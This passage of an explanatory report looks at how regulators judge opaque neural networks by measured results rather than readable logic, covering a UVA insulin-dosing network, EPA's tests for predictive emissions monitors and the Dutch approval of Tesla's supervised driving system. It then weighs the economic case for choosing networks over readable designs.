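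To check how closely the miniature network copied the original algorithm, the team compared the two sets of doses afterwards. Rodrigues and colleagues report that 99% of the network's doses were within 31.7 mU of the original's, and that no deviations occurred when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. At 288 doses a day, the other 1% is about three doses.

A single error of 31.7 mU is harmless, because it changes glucose by less than 2 mg/dL in an adult whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL for each unit of insulin. But if every dose for two hours were too high by that amount, the excess would total 0.76 units, enough to lower glucose by 38 mg/dL. The controller would normally respond to the fall by cutting later doses, but insulin already under the skin would keep working. An assessor should therefore check both how large the errors are and whether they tend to go in the same direction.

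### Rare dangerous doses

Neither trial had a serious adverse event, but both were far too small to rule out rare ones. If something never happens in $n$ independent attempts, its true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence.

The network set about 3,600 doses in the 2024 trial. Even if none was dangerous, the true rate of dangerous doses could be as high as one in 1,200, or one every four days of use. The same calculation for the 2025 trial, which had about 12,100 doses, gives an upper limit of one every two weeks. The real limits are higher, because consecutive doses for the same person aren't independent. To show that serious events happen less than once in ten years of use, a trial would need about 30 person-years without one.

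Trial participants were also at lower risk than many future users. The 2025 trial excluded anyone who had lost consciousness or had a seizure from low glucose in the past year. Participants had to have a companion who could reach them in an emergency, and staff monitored them remotely.

Engineers can test how closely the network copies the optimiser without involving patients, because the optimiser can supply a reference dose for any state. They could compare billions of doses on a computer and concentrate on the states where the network and the optimiser disagree most. Formal proof may also be possible, since the 41 kB network has 384 ReLU units, not many more than the 300 in a public ACAS Xu network. One useful property to prove would be that the network never gives more than the patient's background rate when glucose is below 70 mg/dL and falling. Neither testing nor proof would show that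 the optimiser's own doses are safe.

### Limits outside the network

The optimiser's plans have to stay within its dose limits, but a network only learns to imitate such plans, so it isn't guaranteed to stay within the limits itself. Castillo and colleagues mention a network design with a final step that moves any dose outside the limits back within them. UVA used a different design, so other software has to enforce the limits.

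A few lines of code could do that, but these limits are too loose to prevent harm on their own. At 1,000 mU a minute, a pump would deliver five units in five minutes, enough to lower the adult's glucose by 250 mg/dL. The limit on changes only slows a fault. If a faulty network raised the rate by 50 mU a minute at every step, the patient would receive 2.5 extra units in the first 20 minutes. Pumps commonly have maximum dose settings, but doctors have to set these high enough for a large meal.

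A tighter cap has to depend on current glucose and on how much earlier insulin is still active. *GlucOS* (2024) describes a system that pairs a simple controller with a neural network that predicts meals. The simple controller uses only sensor readings and the pump's record of delivered insulin to calculate how much more the person needs. Engineers could use a similar calculation to limit how far a network's dose may differ from the simple controller's. The limit would need to allow some difference, because the learned model in *GlucOS* outperformed the simple one in simulation and for the one person who used the system.

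Rodrigues and colleagues report that safety limits restricted a median of 5% of recommendations in a trial of PEPPER, a dose adviser that doesn't use a neural network to choose doses. Another system in their review stops insulin when a neural network predicts low glucose, so the network's errors would need checking as well.

Kovatchev's team also called for safety supervision outside the network, according to Rodrigues and colleagues. It is unclear which numerical caps the trial systems applied to the network's chosen dose, and an assessor should ask for them.

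### Permission to test and permission to sell

Castillo and colleagues report that two of their networks received an FDA investigational device exemption. This exemption lets a device be shipped for a study without meeting the other requirements that apply to devices on sale (UCSF, *Complying with FDA Abbreviated Investigational Device Exemption (Abbreviated IDE) Requirements*, 2025). Researchers use it to collect the safety and effectiveness data for a later application (NIAID, *Determining Whether an IDE Is Needed*).

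The paper's abstract calls the exemption "regulatory clearance for clinical testing". This is easy to misread, because "clearance" of a medical device in the United States normally means permission to sell it.

The optimiser that the network copied was also experimental and had not been approved. University of Virginia researchers also helped to develop Control-IQ, an FDA-approved system sold by Tandem, but the university's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) describes it as a separate system.

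The FDA does not appear to have cleared or approved any of the network versions by December 2026. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Virginia's *AI, Full Automation Could Expand Artificial Pancreases to More Diabetes Patients* (2025), expected to deploy systems based on neural networks "over the next couple of years". The recruitment page for a larger home trial, UVA Health's *A Randomized Parallel Clinical Trial Of AIDANET, An Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm*, still describes the system as investigational.

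Copies of the US trial registry give the plans for three larger studies. The details come from PlainTrial's *AIDANET At Home Study* for the first, Tundra Space for the second, and ClinicalTrialsFind for the third:

| Study | Planned size | Start | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults at home, with three ways of handling meals | 40 | September 2025 | July 2026 |
| Children aged 6 to 13 | 36 | July 2025 | March 2026 |
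| Adults, with an added component that learns meal patterns | 50 | April 2026 | April 2027 |

The first trial was still recruiting in June 2026, so if it has finished, it probably finished late. Participants use AIDANET for about 12 weeks each. If all 40 complete the trial without a serious event, that will be about nine person-years of use, enough to suggest that such events happen less than once every three person-years.

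The conference abstract *AI-Based Fully Closed Loop (FCL) Achieves Improved Glycemia vs. Hybrid Closed Loop* describes another study, in which 34 people, including 12 adolescents, tried the network system for five days. This study, too, compared the system with their usual treatment, so it can't show how closely the network copies the optimiser.

An application to sell the system would need more than trial results. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives recommendations on design, laboratory tests, animal studies and labelling. The rules for insulin controllers, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces, require a controller to keep operating safely when it receives data outside its specified bounds. A network returns a dose for any numbers it receives, so ordinary code has to check the inputs first and substitute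 a safe dose if they are out of bounds.

The applicant would also have to test the network on the pump's own chip. UVA justified the network by the limits of a pump's hardware, but the trials have tested it on devices with far more memory and power. The 2024 trial used a prototyping platform connected to a research pump, according to trials.co, and the 2025 trial's equipment included a phone. In the planned 50-person study, the algorithm will run on an iPhone that controls the pump wirelessly, according to Tundra Space.

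The newer versions also do more than copy the optimiser. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming* describes a trial of a component that determines extra insulin for meals. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from their results, so engineers have no optimiser's dose to compare with each of its outputs. They can still cap the component's doses and test them in simulation, but they will have to judge it mainly by its effect on people's glucose.

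## Seeking approval on measured results: emissions monitors and driver assistance

A regulator can approve a system by measuring how well it performs, without requiring anyone to follow its logic. Regulators use clinical trials to do this for insulin systems, while aviation regulators also examine how engineers developed and checked the software. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accepts neural networks that estimate air pollution if their estimates match an instrument's readings. In April 2026, after 18 months of testing, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved a Tesla system that steers, brakes and accelerates under a driver's supervision. Measurement works much better for pollution than for driving, because a tester can compare an estimate with an instrument's reading in about 20 minutes, but fatal crashes are too rare for a few million kilometres of test driving to show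 their rate.

### Replacing a gas analyser

Many power stations and factories have to report how much nitrogen oxide (NOx) leaves their chimneys. The direct way to measure it is to draw gas from the chimney, clean and dry it, and pass it through an analyser. *Monitors* (Mussatti, Groeber and colleagues, 2000), a chapter of EPA's cost manual, reports that probes can clog, water can freeze in the sampling lines, and some of the pollutant can stick to the tubing before it reaches the analyser.

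A predictive emissions monitoring system uses readings such as fuel flow, pressure and power output to estimate pollution. Lower cost is a large part of its appeal. In the 1990s, a company that sold such software said it cost $70,000 to $125,000 to install and certify, against $150,000 to $300,000 or more for analysers. It put yearly maintenance at $10,000 to $20,000, against $50,000 to $80,000. These are a seller's figures, but EPA's *Performance Specification 16 for Predictive Emissions Monitoring Systems* (2009) also gives lower costs as a reason a plant might want one.

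The neural network here replaces a gas analyser. The analyser measures the gas and contains no logic linking fuel flow to pollution, so the plant loses no readable rule by removing it.

Plants could also predict emissions with readable formulas. *Tabular Machine Learning Methods for Predicting Gas Turbine Emissions* (2023) traces predictive emissions systems back to a 1973 model based on thermodynamics, and describes a Siemens Energy model based on the chemistry of combustion. EPA's definition allows a predictive system to use an equation, a graph or a computer program. The cost of analysers is therefore a reason for a plant to predict its emissions, but not to choose an opaque model over a readable one.

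### How EPA tests the estimates

EPA's *Performance Specification 16* (2023) sets out the test. The plant first states the range of each input, called the operating envelope, and finishes training the model. Testers then measure the gas in the chimney with an approved reference method at low, middle and high load while the software makes its estimates.

A plant that uses the system to show continual compliance with a limit needs at least 27 of these comparison runs, nine at each load. A plant that uses it only to report excess emissions needs nine runs, three at each load. With a typical sampling method, each run takes at least 21 minutes, so 27 runs take about nine and a half hours.

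The main result is called relative accuracy, although a lower figure is better:

$$RA=\frac{|\bar d|+|cc|}{\overline{RM}}\times100\%,\qquad cc=t\,\frac{S_d}{\sqrt n}$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average difference between the estimates and the reference readings, $\overline{RM}$ is the average reference reading, and $S_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. The term $cc$ allows for the small number of runs $n$. For nine runs, $t$ is 2.306.

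Suppose the reference readings average 50 parts per million (ppm) at middle load. The estimates are 3 ppm too low on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 3 ppm. Then $cc$ is 2.3 ppm and the relative accuracy is $(3+2.3)/50$, or 10.6%. The limit depends on the level of pollution:

| Level measured | Limit |
|---|---|
| Above 100 ppm | Relative accuracy of 10% |
| 10 to 100 ppm | Relative accuracy of 20% |
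| Below 10 ppm | Average difference of 2 ppm |

The example passes at this load. A system for continual compliance must pass at all three loads, and it also faces three statistical tests:

- **Bias.** If the average difference is larger than $cc$, the plant has to correct future estimates by a fixed factor. In the example, 3 is larger than 2.3, so the plant needs the correction. With a standard deviation of 6 ppm, $cc$ would be 4.6 and the plant wouldn't need it, so a noisier system can avoid a correction that a steadier one needs.
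- **Variance.** The estimates and the reference readings must vary by similar amounts, apart from differences that chance could explain.
- **Correlation.** The estimates must rise and fall with the reference readings, with a correlation of at least 0.8. This would catch a program that had learned only the plant's average. EPA waives the test if the plant can't vary its emissions enough.

Predictive systems face a stricter accuracy limit than the analysers they replace. After EPA proposed the specification in 2005, several commenters objected that analysers used for the same purpose had a 20% limit. In the final rule of 2009, EPA answered that the 20% limit reflected the instruments of the 1970s, and that test data showed most predictive systems could meet 10%. But it relaxed the limit for low readings, where errors in the reference method matter more.

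After approval, the plant still checks its sensors every day and compares the estimates with a portable analyser or the reference method every quarter, using at least three half-hour measurements. Once a year, a nine-run test replaces the quarterly one. If the system passes everything for a year, one mid-year check can replace the quarterly ones. If it fails, or if the turbine ages or the process changes enough to alter emissions significantly, the plant must repeat the original certification.

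EPA also does not accept estimates made outside the operating envelope as evidence of compliance, and it allows the plant to burn only fuels that the tests or the training covered.

If the plant's estimates come from a model based on physics, it must state the physical assumptions. If they come from a model fitted to data, such as a neural network, it must make the training data available, but no one has to explain the network's weights.

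### A network that passed

EPA approved a neural network to monitor emissions from a gas turbine in Dearborn, Michigan, before finishing this specification. *Approval of the Predictive Emission Monitoring System Installed on Unit GT3100* (2006) used separate rules for plants that trade pollution allowances. Those rules require 720 hours of paired readings, or 30 days of operation. Texas regulators had considered the 30 days impractical and allowed certification in two or three days, according to *Predictive Emission Monitoring Systems*, an early account by a software vendor.

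The network estimated NOx from seven inputs, including power output, gas flow and steam flow. Over the 720 hours, its estimates had a correlation of 0.978 with the analyser's readings, well above the required 0.8. They also passed the tests for bias and variance.

The correlation requirement isn't very demanding for this turbine. The 720 hours include 120 hours of starting up and shutting down, when the turbine wasn't using its low-pollution combustion method. If emissions hardly varied during normal running, the published variances imply that a program reporting one fixed number for those 120 hours and another for normal running could have reached a correlation of about 0.87.

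Errors were also larger during starts and stops than the average shows. EPA's confidence figures imply that the typical error in a single hour was about 0.018 pounds of NOx per million British thermal units of fuel (lb/mmBtu) during starts and stops, and about 0.005 in normal running.

Later audits are also lenient, allowing an average error of up to 0.020 lb/mmBtu, twice the 0.01 lb/mmBtu that the 2009 specification would allow. In normal running the turbine emits at most 10 ppm, or about 0.037 lb/mmBtu at the 15% oxygen level usually used to report turbine emissions, so an average error of more than half the true value could pass.

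The approval sets stricter requirements for unfamiliar inputs. The software checks that each input is within its own range and that the training data included a similar combination of inputs, so a reading can be invalid even if every input is in range. The software also compares sensors with one another every minute. To set the alarm, engineers fail sensors on purpose, first one at a time and then in pairs, and measure how much the estimate changes.

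When the system goes outside its limits for too long, the plant has to report 0.275 lb/mmBtu, more than seven times the turbine's emissions at 10 ppm. Higher reported emissions use up more allowances, so the owner has a financial reason to keep the network within the range where it works. An insulin pump or an aircraft has no equally safe default value.

EPA's approach depends on measuring every plant. *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data* (2026) considers a fleet of 57 turbines where only one has emissions measurements. It proposes rating each estimate by signs such as the model's uncertainty and how far the inputs are from the training data. These ratings can show which estimates to distrust, but someone still has to measure emissions from the other 56 turbines to find out whether the estimates are right.

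### Tesla's move from code to networks

Tesla's driving software once used networks mainly to interpret camera images, and hand-written code to choose the car's path. At the company's AI Day in September 2022, its engineers said that changing part of that code saved computing time. Numerical optimisation took 1 to 5 milliseconds to work out one possible path, while a small network trained on human driving and on answers from a slower solver took about 0.1 milliseconds.

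Suppose the software has to consider 100 paths, one after another, at a busy junction. At 5 milliseconds per path, this takes half a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres in that time. At 0.1 milliseconds per path, it takes a hundredth of a second, and the car travels about 14 centimetres. The software faces the same kind of time limit as ACAS Xu, which has a one-second deadline. Tesla kept ordinary code at this stage to check the proposed paths for collisions and comfort.

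In early 2024, version 12 went much further, replacing more than 300,000 lines of code for driving on city streets with one network trained on millions of video clips, according to Tesla's release notes. The notes don't mention a computing limit. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's driving software, later gave several reasons for using a single network. He said that human judgement is hard to write down as rules, that information gets lost between separate modules, and that a network can learn to handle rare situations from more data. His only reason related to computing was that a network takes a predictable time to run.

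Computing time therefore explains much of the 2022 change, but the company seems to have removed the 300,000 lines mainly to improve the driving and reduce the labour of writing rules. Outsiders cannot separate the causes more precisely without a test of both versions on the same computer.

The change also removed a way of checking the network. Engineers train an ACAS Xu network to reproduce a table, so they can compare the two in every state. Tesla trained version 12 on human driving, not on the old code's decisions, and people drive in many acceptable ways. An assessor therefore has no list of right answers and must rely mostly on how the car behaves.

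### What the Dutch authority approved

RDW approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on 10 April 2026, making the Netherlands the first European country to allow it on public roads. The agency says it tested the software for 3,000 hours on a closed track and over roughly 1.8 million kilometres of public road in Europe (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*).

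The legal basis appears to combine two sets of rules. UN Regulation 171 covers systems that help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval regulation lets one country grant provisional approval to a new technology that doesn't fit existing rules, if the manufacturer shows that it is at least as safe as those rules require. Other countries can then accept the approval. After the member states vote, the European Commission decides whether to extend it to the whole EU. The Tesla case has followed these steps.

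Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must stay attentive and remain fully responsible. The rules forbid sleeping or reading while the system is on, according to NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026).

The Dutch regulator RDW considers Tesla's system at least as safe as comparable technology already on the road, such as BMW's and Ford's hands-free systems, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026). Those two systems work on motorways, while Tesla's also works in cities and on rural roads, where the car must deal with cyclists, pedestrians and junctions. Matching their safety therefore doesn't show that Tesla's system is safe in a city.

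### Disputed safety statistics

In June 2026, Reuters reported that Tesla had given RDW and the Swedish authorities misleading safety statistics. Tesla claimed its system was up to ten times safer than human drivers and could have saved 32,000 lives. Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers Reuters consulted called the data misleading marketing, Gore-Langton writes.

NL Times describes several of their objections. Tesla counted its own crashes only when an airbag deployed, but compared them with US figures that included milder crashes. If airbags deployed in one crash out of five, this method would make Tesla's cars look five times safer than other cars even if they crashed just as often. Tesla also compared its cars with the average American car, which is much older and lacks newer safety technology. The estimate of lives saved assumed that Teslas would replace every vehicle in the United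 States, including trucks and motorcycles.

The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, accepted that the figures were open to question but refused to reopen the approval. He told parliament that the figures "played no part in the RDW's positive assessment". RDW denied that Tesla had misled it. The agency said it had relied partly on Tesla's data but had also done independent tests, NL Times reports. Karremans's statement and RDW's can both be true if RDW used other data from Tesla. RDW would have to publish which data it used to settle this, but Karremans said only that the government would consider sharing the research with parliament.

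Tesla also produced a study of driving in Europe, which it said it shared with EU regulators in April. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), a Reuters investigation, the study compared professional Tesla test drivers using the system with ordinary owners driving their Teslas manually. The test drivers covered only tens or hundreds of thousands of miles, too few to give a crash rate.

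Tesla therefore counted other events, including honking, hard braking and sharp cornering. Researchers told Reuters that hard braking can be a useful sign of danger but honking is a poor one. They also said that nobody has firmly established how any of these events relate to crashes. Relying on professional drivers was also a problem, because they know the system better than ordinary owners do.

### Pressure over the review

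The October investigation drew on hundreds of pages of emails between Tesla and regulators from seven countries. Tesla repeatedly asked RDW to scale back its examination, and had some influence over how RDW would test the system. Some of RDW's replies mentioned "shared" or "mutual" objectives, which worried five experts in the regulation of self-driving cars. RDW responded that contact with a manufacturer is a routine part of an assessment and doesn't compromise its independence.

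Tesla also balked at a bill of €365,000 for the review, according to *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026). By June about 40,000 Teslas were using the system in the Netherlands, so the bill comes to about €9 per car. A company selling that many cars could afford far more testing. Tesla also asked the Dutch to promise that its data would never become public, according to *Tesla Asked The Dutch To Promise Its FSD Data Would Never Go* (Carscoops, 2026).

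Regulators outside the Netherlands are relying heavily on the Dutch review. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group in Brussels, objected to this soon after the approval in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026). EPA's rules avoid this dependence by requiring separate measurements at each plant.

### The November changes and the vote in December

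Some of the sharpest criticism concerned a setting that let drivers choose a speed up to 50% above the posted limit. In September, ETSC (2026) argued that this function broke UN and EU rules. On 3 November, RDW announced that it had approved Tesla's request to reduce the margin to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*).

Where the limit is 50 km/h, the highest setting falls from 75 to 55 km/h. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a car at 75 km/h has nearly twice as much as one at 55. Regulators could argue about this margin because it was a single number, but they would find it much harder to negotiate how cautiously the network approaches a cyclist, since no single setting controls that.

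Tesla also tightened its monitoring of drivers and renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. The European Commission wanted further safety changes before EU-wide approval, according to Jakobi in *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported that the EU had postponed a meeting on the system to 15 December. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, says a vote may take place at that meeting. On 4 December, France's transport minister said France would vote in favour, after months of concern about speed and driver monitoring. France also asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the system on French roads.

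Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that a rejection would invalidate the approvals already granted by the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries.

### Why driving is harder to measure

Karremans said in June that Dutch Teslas had driven 24 million kilometres with the system, about 600 per car, without notable incident. Dutch roads have roughly one death for every 200 million kilometres driven, so average human drivers would probably have had no deaths over 24 million kilometres either. RDW's own 1.8 million kilometres were less than a hundredth of the 200 million in which one death would be expected.

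A regulator can use the $3/n$ rule, applied earlier to insulin doses, to estimate how much driving it would need as evidence. To show with 95% confidence that the system causes no more deaths than average driving, the system would have to cover about 600 million kilometres without a death. At the pace of the first two months, that would take Dutch drivers about four and a half years. Showing that the system was ten times safer would require ten times the distance. Less serious crashes are more common, so they could provide evidence sooner, but only if everyone counted them the same way.

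These results also measure the driver and the software together. Suppose the software makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 kilometres and the driver misses one in a thousand of them. The car then crashes once every 10 million kilometres. If drivers come to trust the system and miss two in a thousand, crashes double, even though the software hasn't changed. A good record with attentive early users, or with Tesla's professional drivers, may therefore not last. Stricter driver monitoring could improve safety as much as a better network.

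| | Emissions monitor | Supervised driving |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Instrument readings from the same chimney | Crash rates for similar cars, drivers and roads |
| Evidence needed | 27 runs, about nine and a half hours of sampling | Hundreds of millions of kilometres for deaths |
| Effect of one bad output | A small error in a reported average | Possibly a death |
| Outside the tested conditions | The estimate doesn't count | The driver has to notice and take over |
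| After a significant change | The plant repeats the certification | RDW has to approve changes, but how much it retests is unclear |

The EPA can tolerate errors in single readings partly because it is concerned with total pollution over time. A low average error is a reasonable standard for emissions monitors, but a driver-assistance system with a low average error can still make a fatal mistake.

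Regulators could make the evidence on driving more useful by requiring Tesla to report the distance driven and every crash, separately for each software version and type of road. They would also need the same figures for the same cars when people drive them without the system. Independent researchers could then check the comparison if the data were released.

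## Judging whether cost pressure works against interpretability

EPA and RDW judged systems mainly by measured results, so the developers did not have to make the logic readable. Where no rule requires readable logic, cost may decide whether engineers keep it. The argument that cost pressure works against interpretability has five premises:

1. A limit on memory, time, power or money rules out the transparent design.
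2. A neural network fits within the limit.
3. The developer gets the saving at once.
4. The cost of opacity comes later or falls on other people.
5. Nobody makes the developer pay that cost.

All five rarely hold in the same case, but when they do, a developer can profit from choosing a network even if the choice does more harm than good overall.

### Whether only a network fits

For ACAS Xu, the memory target ruled out the full table of scores, but practical limits also ruled out some opaque designs. Julian and colleagues considered support vector machines, which make predictions from a weighted selection of the training examples and are about as hard to read as a network. The number of training steps grows at least with the square of the number of examples, so 120 million examples would take on the order of $10^{16}$ steps. They also dismissed image-compression methods such as JPEG2000,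 because the software would have to unpack the whole table into memory before it could handle several intruders.

The judgment that a limit rules out every transparent design also depends on which designs people have tried. In 2018 no known exact method met the target and kept the scores. Boniol and colleagues have since fitted the advisories, though not the scores, into 12 MB of decision diagrams. The limit therefore no longer rules out every transparent design for a system that needs only advisories.

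In other cases the limit was never firm. Nobody has shown that a compact solver won't fit in an insulin pump, and Tesla seems to have replaced most of its driving code for reasons other than computing time.

The second premise is much safer, because engineers can make a network almost any size. Andrej Karpathy's *Software 2.0* (2017) is the best-known account of why networks suit limited hardware. Karpathy, then Tesla's director of AI, argued that networks were replacing hand-written programs across the industry. A network does the same amount of arithmetic for every input, uses a fixed amount of memory, and can't get stuck in an endless loop. Because it consists mostly of multiplications and comparisons with zero, chipmakers can build cheap hardware for it.

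These are advantages over a program with many branches or a solver whose running time varies, but not over a lookup table, which also does a fixed amount of work in a fixed amount of memory. A fixed amount of arithmetic also doesn't guarantee a fixed running time. On one of the boards that Boniol and colleagues tested, the network's slowest answer took over 30 times as long as its average one.

Karpathy also points out that an engineer can remove half of a network's channels, retrain it, and get a program that runs twice as fast and works a bit worse. Some networks shrink even more. Halving the 50 units in each layer of a public ACAS Xu network would cut its multiplications from 13,000 to 3,375, about a quarter as many, because each layer would have half as many units and each unit half as many inputs. An engineer can therefore keep shrinking a network until it meets a limit, though it will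 make more errors.

Karpathy's main reason for preferring networks, though, was that they work better, not that they suit the hardware. He describes the resulting choice, with illustrative percentages, as one between a "90% accurate model we understand, or 99% accurate model we don't". That trade-off applies to tasks such as recognising images, where nobody can write good rules. It doesn't apply to ACAS Xu, because the network there only approximates a reference table, so accuracy favours the transparent design and only the hardware limit favours the network.

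Neural networks also haven't replaced ordinary code as widely as the essay suggests. Bytepawn's *Karpathy*, a blog post about a later talk, disputes that this replacement is happening and reports that some developers use AI coding tools to write routine code and tests. An opaque model used this way can make readable software cheaper to produce.

### Who gets the saving and who pays

Google could benefit from its smaller speech recogniser as soon as it released the software, but a manufacturer of aircraft equipment cannot benefit from a smaller network until a regulator approves it. A strict approval process therefore delays the saving as well as adding to the cost.

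Some costs of opacity come later, when the developer has to retrain the network for changed requirements, produce much of the evidence again, and investigate failures without readable logic. Companies often give less weight to distant costs. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a $1 million bill due in ten years counts as about $386,000 today.

Opaque models can also harm people who had no part in choosing them. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) gives the example of scores that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. A company can profit from keeping its formula secret, even though a wrong score can send a defendant to prison.

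Some drawbacks of switching to a neural network have causes other than opacity, though opacity is easy to blame. The ACAS Xu scores were already hard to interpret, so when the engineers replaced them with neural networks, they mainly lost a finite list that they could check completely.

Whether anyone makes the developer pay varies most between industries:

| Case | Who pays for evidence or errors |
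|---|---|
| Aircraft equipment | The manufacturer pays for the evidence before it can sell |
| Emissions monitor | The plant pays for tests, and may have to report a high default figure when the estimate is invalid |
| Driver assistance | The manufacturer pays for a review, but other road users bear part of the risk |
| Speech recogniser | Users correct the mistakes themselves |

Liability law can also move the cost back to the developer. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that a defect is likely. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so nobody will know for some time how courts apply it to neural networks.

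### Comparing the total cost

An engineer can test the economic argument by adding up the cost of each design over the product's life. For $N$ units, the total is

$$C(N)=D+H+A+kU+vN$$

Here $D$ is the cost of development, $H$ the cost of certifying new hardware, $A$ the cost of assuring the software, $U$ the cost of each of $k$ updates, and $v$ the extra hardware in each unit. No published figures cover all of these for ACAS Xu. The following numbers are illustrative:

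| | Table on a bigger computer | Network on the existing computer |
|---|---|---|
| Development | $0.5 million | $1.0 million |
| Certifying the computer | $2.0 million | none |
| Assuring the software | $1.0 million | $5.0 million |
| Five updates | $0.5 million | $3.0 million |
| Total fixed cost | $4.0 million | $9.0 million |
| Extra hardware per unit | $2,000 | none |

The network costs $5 million more before the first sale and then saves $2,000 on each unit. The two designs cost the same at

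$$N=\frac{9{,}000{,}000-4{,}000{,}000}{2{,}000}=2{,}500\ \text{units}$$

A manufacturer that sells 500 units would spend $5 million on the table or $9 million on the network. At 10,000 units, the table would cost $24 million and the network would still cost $9 million.

Stricter assurance raises the break-even point if it adds more to the network's costs than to the table's. Cheaper hardware raises it too, because each unit then saves less:

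| Assurance | Network's extra fixed cost | Break-even if a unit saves $2,000 | Break-even if a unit saves $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | $0.5 million | 250 units | 25,000 units |
| Moderate | $5 million | 2,500 units | 250,000 units |
| Strict | $20 million | 10,000 units | 1 million units |

Cost pressure towards neural networks should therefore be strongest for lightly regulated mass-market products, such as phones, and weakest for specialised equipment that sells in small numbers under strict regulation.

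Although strict rules for software can push engineers away from a network, strict rules for hardware can lead them to choose one. This may apply to ACAS Xu, where engineers avoided new hardware because of the cost of certification. If certifying the bigger computer cost $8 million instead of $2 million, the table's fixed cost would be $10 million, and the network would be cheaper from the first unit.

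The developer's break-even point can also be too low when others bear part of the cost. Suppose the network's errors cause other people an average of $1,000 of extra harm per unit. The developer still saves $2,000 per unit and breaks even at 2,500 units. Counting everyone's costs, the saving is only $1,000 per unit and the break-even point is 5,000 units. If the developer sells between 2,500 and 5,000 units, it profits from a choice that leaves people worse off overall. If the harm exceeds $2,000 per unit, the network is not worth using overall at any sales volume. Making the developer pay for the harm would remove the difference between the two calculations.

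A compact transparent design can cost less than either alternative at any number of units. Suppose a decision diagram costs $1.5 million to develop, $1 million to assure and $0.5 million to update, for a total of $3 million, and runs on the existing computer. Rudin acknowledges that interpretable models can take a lot of effort and expertise to build, but high sales spread that cost over more units. Spending an extra $3 million on a readable design adds only $3 per unit if the manufacturer sells a million.

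### When limits favour readable models

A tight limit sometimes leads an engineer to choose a readable model. STMicroelectronics makes motion sensors that can run several small decision trees on the chip itself. The sensor calculates a few quantities from recent movement, such as how much the acceleration varies, and a tree compares them with thresholds to classify the wearer as still, walking or running. The device's main processor can sleep until the result changes, which saves power.

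A tree with 256 leaves can reach an answer in eight comparisons, while each of the small ACAS Xu networks needs over 10,000 multiplications. Engineers train these trees on recorded data, as they would a network, but the chip limits the trees' size, and a person can read a small tree. Some of the company's later sensors have a looser limit and contain a small programmable processor that can also run neural networks, so engineers can choose an opaque method that the earlier chips ruled out.

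Engineers can also replace a neural network with a decision tree. *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents Metis, a system for neural networks that control internet traffic, for example by choosing the quality of a video stream. Metis runs the trained network, records its decisions in many situations, and fits a tree to the record, giving extra weight to situations where a wrong decision does the most harm. The trees were smaller and faster than the networks and performed almost as well, and operators could read and adjust them.

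This is the reverse of the ACAS Xu replacement, and it wouldn't necessarily work there, since even large trees copied the table less accurately than the network did. An ordinary tree tests one input at a time, so it fits a boundary well if it depends on a single threshold. Whether two aircraft will collide depends on distance, speed and direction together, so a tree has to approximate that boundary with many small steps, which uses memory.

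Rudin claims more broadly that when the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as age or number of previous arrests, simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones. Rudin expects this because if many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. For example, a three-rule model using age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests in Florida about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial scoring system.

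Later comparisons support only part of this claim. *Why Do Tree-Based Models Still Outperform Deep Learning on Typical Tabular Data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) found that tree-based models beat neural networks on data sets of about 10,000 examples. But the best of those models combined many trees, and hundreds of trees are hard to follow at once. *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) then presented a neural network that outperformed the leading tree-based methods on data sets of up to 10,000 examples. Opaque models can therefore be the most accurate even on tables of meaningful quantities. However, these studies compared accuracy across many data sets, and a small average advantage doesn't show that a particular application needs an opaque model.

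### The cases that go unpublished

Published cases probably make replacement by networks look more common than it is. An engineer who finds that a smaller table works has little to publish, while one who replaces a table with a network a thousandth of its size has a good paper. Suppose 100 projects consider a network, 30 adopt one and 70 keep their original logic. If half of the adopters and a tenth of the others publish, readers see 15 replacements and seven rejections, so replacements make up 68% of the published cases but only 30% of all cases.

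The same bias can affect comparisons within a paper. Engineers who have spent months on a network may spend only days on the alternatives. Christensen and colleagues, for instance, left the plain array of advisories out of their comparison.

Companies such as chipmakers may keep cases of the opposite kind secret, because they have commercial reasons not to describe the networks they install. Failures are sometimes published, as with learned database indexes. Published cases can show how replacement happens, but not how often a resource limit leads to an opaque design.

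### What readable reasoning costs in a language model

A related pressure applies to language models, although they were never transparent. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can read these steps even though the model's weights remain opaque.

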